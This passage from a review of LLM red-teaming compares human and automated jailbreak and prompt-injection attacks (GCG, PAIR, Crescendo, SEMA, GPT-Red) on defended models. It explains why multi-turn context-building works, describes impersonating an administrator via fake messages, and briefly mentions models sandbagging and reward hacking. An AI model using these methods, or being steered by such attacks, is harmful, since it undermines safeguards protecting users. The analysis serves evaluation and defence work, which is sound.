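| Request sent unchanged | 25.6% → 12.2% | 17.8% → 4.1% | 26.7% → 5.6% |

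AutoDAN-Turbo did best on five of the six targets, although TAP did better in Havaei and colleagues' comparison. TAP beat PAIR on all six. Mehrotra and colleagues also found TAP stronger than PAIR, so this ranking is one of the better supported in the literature.

GCG did worse than the unchanged request on three of the six targets. An attacker can always send the request without a suffix, so a competent use of GCG should never do worse than that. The result is better evidence about this run than about gradient search, which Geisler and colleagues made far more effective by changing its objective.

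On the protected Llama model, an evaluator would have reported a vulnerability of 2.2% using only GCG and 22.8% using AutoDAN-Turbo. Adding AutoDAN-Turbo or TAP would therefore probably have raised Scale AI's combined automated rates, but would have been much less likely to close the 43-point gap on RR.

Yu and colleagues also tested X-Teaming, an automated attacker that holds conversations, on 158 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 94.9% of them against the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and 79.1% against the protected version. The best single-prompt attack succeeded on 75.0% and 42.8%, so DACE gave much less protection against conversations than against single prompts. Part of X-Teaming's lead comes from trying ten strategies per request, only one of which has to work. Individual strategies succeeded 50.7% of the time on the ordinary model and 37.5% on the protected one.

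The same study includes two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, but it tested them on 600 requests from another collection, so their rates aren't comparable with those in the table. DACE's attacker succeeded on 67.7% of requests, averaged over four models it had not trained against, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. The attacker trained with a rival method, MAGIC, averaged 43.9% midway through training and 14.3% at the end, after its attacks had become much less varied. Because training can double an attacker's success rate or cut it by more than half, reinforcement learning can't be given a single rank among attack methods.

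### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

To avoid relying on weak default attacks, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each of the 12 defences they tested. Two of the defences protect against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. This is a good way to test whether the defences are robust, but the results can't be used to rank the attackers, because most defences faced only one automated method.

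Reinforcement learning broke all four defences it was used against. The evolutionary search was used against the other eight, all in prompt-injection scenarios from AgentDojo. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's fixed attack template. Every defence except the last one in the table, which is itself a model, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its underlying model.

| Defence | Fixed template | Evolutionary search |
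|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% |

PIGuard and MELON looked perfect against the template. The search broke both in most scenarios, though PIGuard resisted it better than the other defences. But Gemini completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence. A filter that blocks so much ordinary material will also block some attacks, and the ASR against it would probably rise if someone loosened it enough for users to tolerate.

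### More than 500 people against one search

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with people by running a prompt-injection competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that AgentDojo inserted into something the agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls before trying again. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants whether a defence was running. The search had an advantage over the participants because it received the filters' verdicts and confidence scores.

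The competition and the search had 29 scenarios in common, covering several models and defences. At least one person broke each scenario, while the search broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

How much of the gap comes from comparing a crowd with a single run depends on what further runs would have found. Suppose a new run has a chance *q* of breaking a scenario on which the first run failed. The chance that at least one of *R* new runs breaks it is then

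$$1 - (1-q)^R$$

The search failed on nine of the 29 scenarios. If *q*, the chance that one more run breaks a given one of these, is 20%, ten more runs should break about eight of the nine and bring the total to about 97%. If *q* is 2%, they should break one or two, for a total of about 75%. The large differences between runs suggest that *q* is not tiny, but Nasr and colleagues did not test this, so the size of the crowd's real advantage is unknown.

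Comparing the search with individuals avoids this problem but has others. The best individual led by about two scenarios out of 29. People also spread their effort unevenly, and someone who enters every scenario in an open competition is unlikely to be typical. The results are consistent with one run of the search being about as good as one dedicated participant in 2025, but they don't support the stronger claim that people had an ability the search lacked.

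The crowd's 100% is still the right lower bound on vulnerability, because a real attacker may also be part of a crowd. But it seems to conflict with the competition's detailed results, which give success rates for 30 combinations of model and scenario, each with and without a defence. Five of those 60 rates are 0.0%. One is for Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, and the other four are for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, with and without the Protect AI filter.

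These rates are calculated over submissions, whereas the 100% is calculated over scenarios. A rate that rounds to 0.0% could still include a success if a scenario drew more than 2,000 submissions. The test of success may also have differed, because the main comparison dropped the competition's rule that the agent must still finish the user's task. An attack that hijacked GPT-5 but kept it from finishing the user's task could therefore count as a failure in the detailed results and a success in the comparison.

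A third possibility is that the five combinations were not among the 29 shared scenarios. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nasr and colleagues also say that competitors beat every challenge. Most likely, the 100% is correct under the looser test but is based on very few successes against the hardest models, and the user might have noticed some of those successes.

The submission rates are a poor measure of the defences. In 17 of the 30 combinations, the rate was higher with the defence than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash in one scenario, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard running and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part and what they tried. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, which encouraged them to keep submitting shorter versions of an attack that already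 worked.

### Equal numbers of queries

Giving every attacker the same number of queries is one way to make their effort comparable. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-OSS-20B as the target in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and report that their automated system made 3.9 times as many discoveries as experts. In this system, a language model wrote test prompts and an evolutionary search mutated them, with rules that kept the prompts varied and spread over six kinds of misbehaviour.

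| Attacker | Validated failures |
|---|---|
| Automated search | 47 |
| AdvPrompter, a model trained to write attacks | 23 |
| Public attack templates | 18 |
| Three experts | 12 |
| Random prompts | 5 |

Whether an equal query limit favours people or programs depends on its size. A small limit favours people, who can put several minutes of thought into each message. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people collectively needed fewer queries than the search to break the same share of scenarios. A large limit favours programs, because people get tired or run out of time before they can use it well. The automated system's limit was 1,000 prompts, and three experts sharing that many would each have had to write more than 300, so an equal limit probably favoured the program here.

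The experts also found fewer failures than a collection of public templates, so the 3.9 is a ratio to a weak human result. An experienced red-teamer knows those templates and can start from them, which suggests that the experts had little time or followed a restrictive procedure.

The discoveries differ from those in the other comparisons because most are neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections. The six categories include sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, and reward hacking, in which it satisfies a metric without doing the task. In one example of "data exfiltration", a model invented realistic personal details, which may be undesirable but leaks nothing. The number of discoveries also depends on when two similar findings count as one, which isn't a problem when attackers work through a fixed list of test cases. The study is reasonable evidence that an automated search can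 find many kinds of failure, but weak evidence about how it compares with skilled people.

### GPT-Red against people

By July 2026 an automated attacker appeared to have overtaken people at prompt injection. OpenAI announced that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from OpenAI's internal copy of the 464-participant competition of late 2025, and GPT-Red had not trained on them.

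Wallace and colleagues also tested a third attacker, GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training. It roughly matched the human average when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, and did much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still, even after the same number of test queries, so its lead over GPT-5.5 comes from its training as well as from making more queries.

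The human figure of 13% is hard to reconcile with the original competition, whose organisers reported that participants broke each model, including GPT-5.1, in at least 35.1% of the scenarios that counted. Unless OpenAI's copy used different scenarios or a stricter test, the 13% is almost certainly not the share of scenarios that participants broke. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates, so the 13% is probably an average over many human attacks, including poor ones.

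GPT-Red could discard its weak drafts and submit the best, so a comparison meant to give a lower bound on worst-case vulnerability should use the human crowd's best results rather than their average. The human figure would then be at least 35.1%. GPT-Red may well still be ahead, but by much less than the gap between 84% and 13% suggests.

The conditions favoured GPT-Red in other ways too. People wrote their attacks in 2025, whereas GPT-Red was built on a later model and trained in a very large run against earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1 itself. Human participants had models from several companies to attack and no special reason to concentrate on GPT-5.1. They could also read the target's replies and revise their attacks, so GPT-Red's access to the target was an advantage over the average human attempt but not over the most persistent participants.

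Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people might think of new scenarios or kinds of attack. The comparison could not test this, because people had already designed the scenarios and GPT-Red only had to fill in the injected text. It also did not cover jailbreaks or conversations, where GPT-Red had less training and people did well in the Scale AI experiment.

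GPT-Red also succeeded outside benchmarks, against a vending-machine agent that Andon Labs had built to deal with customers on Slack. It fooled the agent by using made-up message data to pose as a trusted administrator. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can succeed on a live system whose details the attacker doesn't fully know. The result can't be used to rank GPT-Red against human red-teamers, because no person attempted the same goals under the same conditions.

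### Replaying old human attacks on GPT-5.6

When OpenAI replayed the 2025 competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, none of them really worked. Participants had written the attacks for older models, and nobody had read GPT-5.6's replies or changed an attack in response, so the result doesn't show that people can no longer inject prompts into GPT-5.6.

In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, a fixed attack's success rate was a very poor guide to an adaptive attacker's. AgentDojo's template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the evolutionary search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. A large collection of human attacks is a much harder test than one template, so replaying such a collection may underestimate GPT-5.6's vulnerability by less. But people who can adapt their attacks could still succeed often, even if every replayed attack fails.

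The collection may also have been unusually easy for GPT-5.6. By training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 had learned to resist the competition's most successful strategy, which was to imitate the agent's own reasoning. A person using that strategy today would soon notice that it fails and try another.

Some fresh attacks did succeed. GPT-Red's success rate of below 4% against GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts in the competition's scenarios, so the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked could be higher. Wallace and colleagues held out whole scenarios and the most successful of GPT-Red's stored attacks for harder tests. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets, though grading errors keep any model from reaching 100%.

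Yin and colleagues also showed that at least one GPT-5.6 model, GPT-5.6-Luna, was highly vulnerable to an attacker that could learn from the model's replies, as human attackers can.

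## Why multi-turn attacks succeeded where single-prompt attacks failed

Li and colleagues found that 91.6% of the successful human jailbreaks of HarmBench requests took more than one turn. In the smaller test on RMU, the model trained to lose dangerous biological knowledge, the share was 85.7%. The conversations they released average about five user messages.

These shares don't show that the extra turns were necessary. The red-teamers had no reason to use as few messages as possible, and anyone who retried in the same chat after a refusal used at least two turns. Still, only 8.4% of their successes took a single message. If those successes were spread evenly across the defences, single messages succeeded on only about 4% of requests to the circuit-breaker model, compared with 5.4% for PAIR alone. Most of the red-teamers' advantage over automated attacks came in multi-turn chats.

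A conversation can get around a refusal. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a chatbot has been told not to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, and refuses when a user asks directly. The user could instead ask who the suspects are, which of them have alibis, and whose alibi the detective disproves. By then, "What happens to him at the end?" looks like an ordinary question about the plot, but the answer reveals the murderer.

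At least five explanations could account for the success of such conversations:

- Developers did most of their safety training on short exchanges, so it works less well later in a conversation.
- Earlier turns build a context that makes the last request look acceptable.
- The attacker learns from each refusal what to change.
- People had more attempts than the automated attacks.
- People search over ideas and framings, while attacks such as GCG search over tokens.

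An ordinary conversation between a person and a model involves all five, so only experiments that remove some of them can show which ones matter.

### The same content in one message or several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, tested the effect of splitting a jailbreak across several messages. Their attack replaces the harmful words in a request with harmless ones and supplies a key for translating them back. One version puts the key and the coded request in a single prompt. The other sends the same text in pieces, with one entry of the key per message and the coded request last. The researchers tried both versions on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and labelled the replies by hand.

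The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1%. Among attacks that the target understood, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%. Each version had one attempt, and its messages were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not learn from the replies. If safety training simply wore off after a few turns, the gap should have been much larger.

The averages combine models with different results. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split across several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked across several turns also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt. However, Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once, and even identical prompts can give different results on two runs. If a prompt has a 22% chance of success, two runs will produce exactly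 one success 34% of the time and two successes only 5% of the time. The imbalance on Claude 3 Opus is harder to attribute to chance, but the percentages could come from as few as 12 successes, of which five worked only across several turns and one only as a single prompt.

Splitting an attack across several messages can even make it easier to stop. Gibbs and colleagues also tested a filter in which GPT-4 judged the user's messages. It blocked all the multi-turn versions but missed 14.1% of the single prompts. An attack counted as blocked if the filter flagged any message, so a multi-turn attack gave the filter more chances to catch it. The filter was also strict, flagging 35.7% of harmless multi-turn requests that contained alarming words.

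### Flattening successful conversations

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) turned each of the human jailbreak conversations released by Li and colleagues into a single prompt. They put the user's messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short computer program, and left out the target model's replies. These prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. On one model, they succeeded 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations.

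The comparison favours the flattened prompts because Ha and colleagues took the best result from the three formats but ran each conversation only once. If each format had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time, which is 17.5 points better than a conversation that succeeds 70% of the time. The formats share their content, so their results are not independent and the real benefit of taking the best result is smaller, but it could still explain much of the flattened prompts' lead.

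The original conversations were also at a disadvantage because people had written each message in response to a different model's replies. The next message may not have fitted GPT-4o's replies, whereas someone talking to GPT-4o directly could have adjusted it.

Even so, the experiment shows that these targets could fail without a multi-turn conversation. The user's messages contained most of what the attack needed, and they could all fit in one prompt. These models' worst-case vulnerability to single prompts was therefore high, regardless of what single-prompt searches had found.

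A single-prompt attacker would not necessarily have found the same prompts. People had to hold the conversations first, and Ha and colleagues flattened only the successful ones. Suppose people attempt 100 requests, succeed on 50, and 40 of those successes still work when flattened. The flattened prompts then have an ASR of 80% on the 50 selected requests, but only 40% on the original 100. Flattening also doesn't test the 50 requests on which people failed, some of which might have been vulnerable to a different single prompt.

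### What earlier turns change inside the model

None of Ha and colleagues' targets had the defences that people broke in the original experiment. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that did, the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. They used Crescendo, a jailbreak that some of the same Microsoft researchers had introduced in 2024. Crescendo begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the harmful request, often by asking the target to expand on something in its last reply.

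An attacker model ran Crescendo 20 times for each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns and ten chances to go back and reword a message. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the circuit-breaker model and 64.2% on the same model without the defence. By contrast, the defence's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-prompt attacks not used in its training. The defence cut Crescendo's success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal, but on another the attack succeeded slightly more often against the protected model than the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated judge did not always match their own definition of success, so the absolute rates may be inaccurate.

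The circuit-breaker training used single exchanges, so this result supports the idea that defences don't cover conversations well. To find out what the conversation changed, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the model's internal activations. They trained a classifier on activations from single exchanges to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and it was over 99% accurate on exchanges left out of its training.

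They then gave the model the final harmful reply from each conversation, preceded by varying numbers of earlier turns. As they included more turns, the classifier labelled less of the reply as harmful, usually with a sharp drop after the first extra turn. The reply's wording stayed the same, so the earlier turns must have changed how the model represented it.

To separate the effect of context from the effect of multiple turns, Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted the whole conversation, including the model's own replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results barely changed, and the model generally still gave a harmful answer. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, the classifier labelled far more of the reply as harmful. The defence therefore seems to miss requests that look harmless in context, even when all the context arrives in one message.

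The model's own replies helped create that context in some conversations. When the researchers hid those replies, the classifier sometimes labelled more of the final answer as harmful. In other conversations, hiding them made little difference because the user's messages had created most of the context. This fits Ha and colleagues' success with prompts that left out the replies.

The classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so it may be detecting something other than harmfulness, such as input length. Five successful conversations with two versions of one small model also give only narrow support for a general claim. The pasted conversations are better evidence because they tested what the model did as well as how the classifier labelled its activations.

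### Feedback without memory

A conversation lets the attacker both get feedback and build up context. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated feedback from context in a prompt-injection benchmark. The attacker controls some material that the target reads, such as part of a meeting transcript or a supplier's e-mail, and has up to 15 rounds. It sees the target's reply after each round and can revise its text, but the target starts each round with no record of the earlier ones. The attacks are therefore single prompts refined through feedback, as in PAIR, although the benchmark's title describes them as multi-turn.

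Three models each served as attacker and target in 21 scenarios. For each target, the table shows the share of 315 runs in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have found almost no successful attacks. The targets could not accumulate context, so the later successes must have come from learning or from more attempts.

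In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies with attackers that could not, giving both 15 attempts per run. Attackers with this history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while those without it succeeded in none of 36. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because success required the target to approve unsafe code, and the attacker had supplied a repaired version. Excluding those two still leaves a clear difference of 11 successes to none.

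Part of the benefit may come from avoiding repetition. An attacker that can't see its earlier attempts may keep writing nearly the same injection, so its 15 attempts could amount to far fewer distinct ones. A fairer control would use 15 deliberately different injections. The benefit also depended on the attacker, since Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 for two, with the same number of runs.

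The successful attacks were often specific to their target. Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 successful runs, which worked 67.2% of the time on the original target and 11.8% of the time on the other two models. This drop suggests that extra rounds did more than give the attacker time to find a generally strong injection by chance. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 were an exception, working in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini.

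The target was harder to attack when it could remember earlier rounds. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in three scenarios, the success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the target had this memory. The attacker's instructions in that test still described a target that forgets. When the researchers corrected them, the success rate was even lower, at 14.8%.

Nearly all of the initial drop came from one scenario, in which the target extracts action items from a meeting transcript. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 18 runs when the target had no memory of earlier rounds, but in only one when it did. Across the other two scenarios, successes fell only from 18 to 16 out of 36 runs.

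A failed injection in the target's memory can act as a warning, whereas the opening questions of a Crescendo conversation give little cause for suspicion. This would explain why memory helped the target here, while context helps the attacker in jailbreaks. Many prompt injections also involve no conversation with the attacker, because the agent reads the attacker's text once, in a document. Context therefore probably explains much more about why jailbreaks succeed than about why prompt injections do.

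### More attempts and a search over meaning

In the Scale AI experiment, a successful human jailbreak took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. Someone who sent a message every 30 seconds would send about 35 messages in 17.3 minutes. GCG tests thousands of times as many candidates per request, so the number of attempts can't explain why people did better than GCG.

People broke at least nine times as many requests as PAIR on the circuit-breaker model and LAT, and a modest difference in the number of attempts is far too small to explain that gap. It could explain a little of it, since some human successes may have come from a second or third person, and PAIR makes far fewer attempts than GCG.

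PAIR, like people, searches over meaning by rewriting requests in ordinary language. On these two defences, its results were still much closer to GCG's than to people's, so searching over meaning does not by itself explain why people did better.

However, PAIR was a fairly weak search method. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker, which defeated circuit breakers almost completely, also refined separate prompts instead of building up a conversation. It had more information than Scale AI's red-teamers, but its success still suggests that nearly every request could have succeeded with a single prompt that the automated attacks of 2024 had missed. Conversation may have been an easy way for people to find inputs that worked, though not the only way.

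### Automated attackers that hold conversations

Much of the human advantage against the circuit-breaker model seems to come from conversation, which a program can also use. Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, succeeded 54.2% of the time, close to the human rate of 51.7%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the human rate is a share of 240 requests and people checked the successes. Six single-prompt attacks combined broke only 8.3% of those 240 requests.

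In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five automated multi-turn jailbreaks on 159 HarmBench requests. Each attack could send at most ten messages in total and retry a turn up to three times, but could not start over. An attempt counted as a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | When it writes its messages | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
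|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | After each reply | 67.3% | 18.3% | 63.5% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | After each reply | 59.8% | 25.2% | 59.1% | 39.0% |
| Chain of Attack | In advance | 44.7% | 11.3% | 40.3% | 34.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | In advance | 17.6% | 7.6% | 28.9% | 22.6% |
| ActorBreaker | In advance | 19.5% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 18.9% |

The last three attacks plan a conversation before it starts and revise a message if it fails. The two that write each message after reading the latest reply did better on every target. Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks. Crescendo's success fell substantially when they replaced its method of writing messages with another attack's, while changing how it repaired failed messages or decided when to retry had a smaller effect. This suggests that reading the replies helps in jailbreak conversations, though the attacks that plan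 ahead may have done worse because their plans were poor.

Differences in the number of attempts and in the judges had obscured this ranking. Scored by its own judge, ActorBreaker succeeded on 64.8% of requests to GPT-4o in its original set-up, but only 30.8% under the tighter limits. Crescendo's success rate changed little. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o, under its original limits, fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Extra attempts therefore account for much of the success of some automated multi-turn attacks, but little of the human lead over GCG.

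Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising them and deciding what to do next. The combination outperformed both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. Skilled people also combine these abilities, since they can build on a reply, reword a message or abandon an approach.

### A conversation written in advance

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a jailbreak attacker that never sees the target's replies. It writes all of its messages in advance, and a program sends them one by one, so the target still builds up context. The table compares its ASR with that of other attacks from the same study, on 159 HarmBench requests with one attempt per request.

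| Attack | Turns | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | Several | 70.6% | 79.8% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, which splits up the request | Several | 32.7% | 62.3% |
| Crescendo | Several | 34.0% | 47.8% |
| ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes | One | 69.2% | 29.6% |
| FlipAttack, which reverses the request's text | One | 1.9% | 44.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1, trained by reinforcement learning | One | 21.4% | 15.1% |

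The researchers ran Crescendo's conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and then replayed its messages on Llama, so only the GPT-4.1-mini results test Crescendo's ability to react to replies. SEMA, which does not read replies, did 32 percentage points better than Crescendo on GPT-4.1-mini.

SEMA did learn from feedback, but during training, when it sent its conversations to another model and received a reward based on the final reply. It learned which conversations tend to work, so it didn't need feedback from the target it later attacked. Its success is therefore good evidence for the power of context, but weaker evidence that an attacker doesn't need to learn from refusals.

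A single-prompt attack could do nearly as well when it suited the target. ADV-LLM came within two points of SEMA on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama-3-8B model it was trained against, but did much worse on GPT-4.1-mini. SEMA was also trained against a Llama model, yet its attacks carried over well to GPT-4.1-mini. This may be because ADV-LLM's suffixes depend on how a particular model processes tokens, whereas SEMA's conversations use requests that many models accept as reasonable.

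SEMA's lead was much smaller on GPT-OSS-20B. According to one judge, SEMA and Crescendo both succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench requests. According to another, SEMA succeeded on 39.0% and Crescendo on 35.2%. Crescendo's messages were again replayed from conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, so it might have done better if it could have read GPT-OSS-20B's replies.

The most direct evidence on the number of turns comes from retraining the same small attacker with different limits, from one turn to ten. Success against a small Qwen model rose substantially up to seven turns, then fell at ten. Feng and colleagues suspect that the attacker, with only three billion parameters, could not reliably write good ten-turn conversations. Each run used the same starting weights and reward, so the gains can't have come simply from using a better model. But the total length of the messages rose and fell with the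 success rate, so the benefit could come from more text instead of more turns. A one-turn attacker with a much longer prompt would be a useful comparison.

### What makes conversations hard to automate

In an automated multi-turn attack, there is usually no clear sign of success or failure until late in the conversation. The opening messages may get harmless replies whether the plan is good or hopeless. If the target refuses at turn five, the cause could be the last message or the way the first one introduced the subject. SEMA's training gives the whole conversation one reward, so a clumsy final message also lowers the reward for a good opening.

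The number of possible conversations also grows quickly with the number of turns. An attacker who considers ten messages at each turn has ten possible openings but 100,000 sequences of five messages. Each reply from the target can vary, which creates further branches. SEMA reduces the search by ignoring the replies when it writes its messages, while Crescendo explores one branch at a time and goes back when the target refuses. A skilled person can narrow the search by recognising early that an approach is failing.

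An attacker can also lose sight of its goal. A conversation that avoids every refusal may do so because it has drifted into a harmless subject. Feng and colleagues guard against this with a reward that compares the target's final reply *r* with the original request *q*:

$$R(r, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Alignment}(r, q)\,\big[\mathrm{Risk}(r) + \mathrm{Detail}(r)\big]$$

A judge model scores each part from 0 to 1. Suppose a reply scores 0.8 for risk and 0.9 for detail. If it closely answers the original request and scores 0.9 for alignment, the attacker's reward is about 0.77. If it is mostly about something else and scores 0.2 for alignment, the reward falls to 0.17.

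When the researchers removed the alignment score, average success fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, although the targets refused less often. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms, so the targets never refused but also never gave harmful help.

A weak attack can look strong when the conversation drifts from the original request. On GPT-OSS-20B, ActorAttack got replies without refusal phrases on 88.3% of requests, but a judge that compared the replies with the original requests accepted only 6.5%. One conversation meant to produce a tutorial on identity theft ended with a question about how a famous fraudster had influenced modern security. Attackers that react to the target are especially prone to drift, because a polite deflection can become the subject of their next question. Human red-teamers can also get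 sidetracked, but they know what they wanted and can return to it.

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these difficulties by building a set of 10,389 jailbreak conversations in advance. The conversations have two to six user messages each and cover 2,665 harmful goals. Language models wrote them, and the researchers kept those that several judges found had worked on enough target models. Another model rewrote conversations with mixed results, and the researchers then trained the writing models on the successes before the next round.

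To limit drift, Song and colleagues use a measure of text similarity to discard conversations whose meaning is too far from the original goal. This should catch a change of subject but may miss a change of purpose, because a conversation about preventing identity theft uses much of the same vocabulary as one about committing it.

The benchmark's conversations succeeded more often than those in earlier collections, by up to 34.6 percentage points on GPT-4.1-mini and 54.0 points on a small DeepSeek model. The selection effect from the flattening experiment applies here too, since a collection of conversations that have worked on some models should do well on similar ones. The conversations also can't adapt to a target's replies, so a low score, like a failed replay of old human attacks, is weak evidence that the target would resist a live attacker.

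### Which explanations hold up

For jailbreaks, the best-supported explanation is that earlier messages make the last request look acceptable. Attack conversations kept most of their effectiveness when they were flattened or pasted in instead of held turn by turn, and SEMA succeeded without feedback from its final target. There is also a gap in safety training, but it seems to be a lack of training on misleading context rather than on long conversations. Gibbs and colleagues found that spreading the same words over more turns had only a small effect, so adding long conversations to safety training may help little unless those conversations also disguise their purpose.

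Learning from refusals clearly matters for prompt injection, where Jain and colleagues isolated its effect. It probably matters for jailbreaks too, but Zhang and colleagues' evidence is indirect, and SEMA shows that training the attacker can partly replace learning from refusals. More attempts help some automated attacks but don't explain why humans outperform them by so much. Searching over meaning is probably necessary to build a persuasive conversation, but PAIR searched this way and still failed on most requests.

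It is still unclear how much of the human advantage came from context and how much from feedback. An experiment could separate them by giving every attacker the same jailbreak requests, frozen targets and number of messages, and varying only whether the target remembers earlier messages and whether the attacker sees the replies.

| | Target forgets | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't see replies | Separate prompts written in advance (*a*) | A conversation written in advance (*b*) |
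| Attacker sees replies | Single prompts refined through feedback (*c*) | An ordinary conversation (*d*) |

If the letters stand for the success rates, *b* − *a* is the effect of context alone and *c* − *a* is the effect of feedback alone. The quantity

$$d - b - c + a$$

measures whether the two are worth more together than separately. A large positive value would mean that attackers benefit especially from building on the target's own replies, as Crescendo tries to do.

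Both skilled people and a strong language model should attack under all four conditions, so the experiment also shows how much depends on the attacker being human. Li and colleagues suggested a simpler version that limits people to one turn. Single-prompt testing would be adequate with a better attacker if people who could refine single prompts did almost as well as people in conversation. If they did much worse, evaluators would have to test conversations directly, however good the single-prompt attacker was.

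## What each attacker costs, and how success grows with effort

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide which attackers to run and for how long. Published results are hard to use for this because researchers measure effort in different units: queries to the target, computation, money or hours of skilled work. Access also limits the choice, since an outsider can't run GCG directly on a model whose weights are secret, whatever the budget.

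### Units that do not convert

The amount of work in a query varies. When GCG evaluates a candidate, the target only processes the prompt and the desired opening of the reply, without generating a reply itself, and GCG can evaluate many candidates in parallel. In an agent benchmark, one query can mean running an agent through a whole task with several tool calls.

Query counts also leave out the attacker's computation. In Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, for example, the model that wrote the candidate attacks ran at its maximum thinking budget. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues instead counted the tokens the attacker used, which reflects the attacker's computation but not the target's.

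| Attacker | Attack | Preparation | Effort per test case | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Jailbreak | None | 256,000 candidate evaluations per run (500 steps of 512) | Weights |
| Language-model search (Nasr and colleagues) | Prompt injection | None | Median of 13 to 110 queries if it succeeds, 800 if it fails | Replies and any filter's scores |
| Reinforcement learning (Yin and colleagues) | Prompt injection | Training against up to three targets in turn | 10 attempts | Replies |
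| GPT-Red (Wallace and colleagues) | Mostly prompt injection | About as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model | A limited number of test queries, then one attack | Replies, often token probabilities |
| Expert panel (Li and colleagues) | Jailbreak | Recruiting experienced people | 12.6 to 17.3 minutes per success, at most 30 minutes per person | Replies |
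| Open competition (Nasr and colleagues) | Prompt injection | $20,000 in prizes | Participants' own time | Replies, reasoning and tool calls |

Competitions provide the clearest dollar figures. The 2026 prompt-injection competition offered $40,000 and collected 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than $5 each. The larger 2025 competition, which also included direct attacks by users, paid less than $3 per success. But an evaluator who had to hire the participants would pay far more, because prizes cover only a small part of the work. Nasr and colleagues' $20,000 prize pool comes to less than $40 for each of more than 500 participants, and $8,000 went to the winner, so most people worked for little or nothing.

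### Averages that leave out the failures

The human times in the table cover only successful attacks, so they understate the total time an evaluator needs, which includes failed attempts. Li and colleagues noticed that the average time did not follow the success rate. RR, the circuit-breaker defence, was the hardest to break, but successful attacks on it were quicker on average than those on two of the other three defences.

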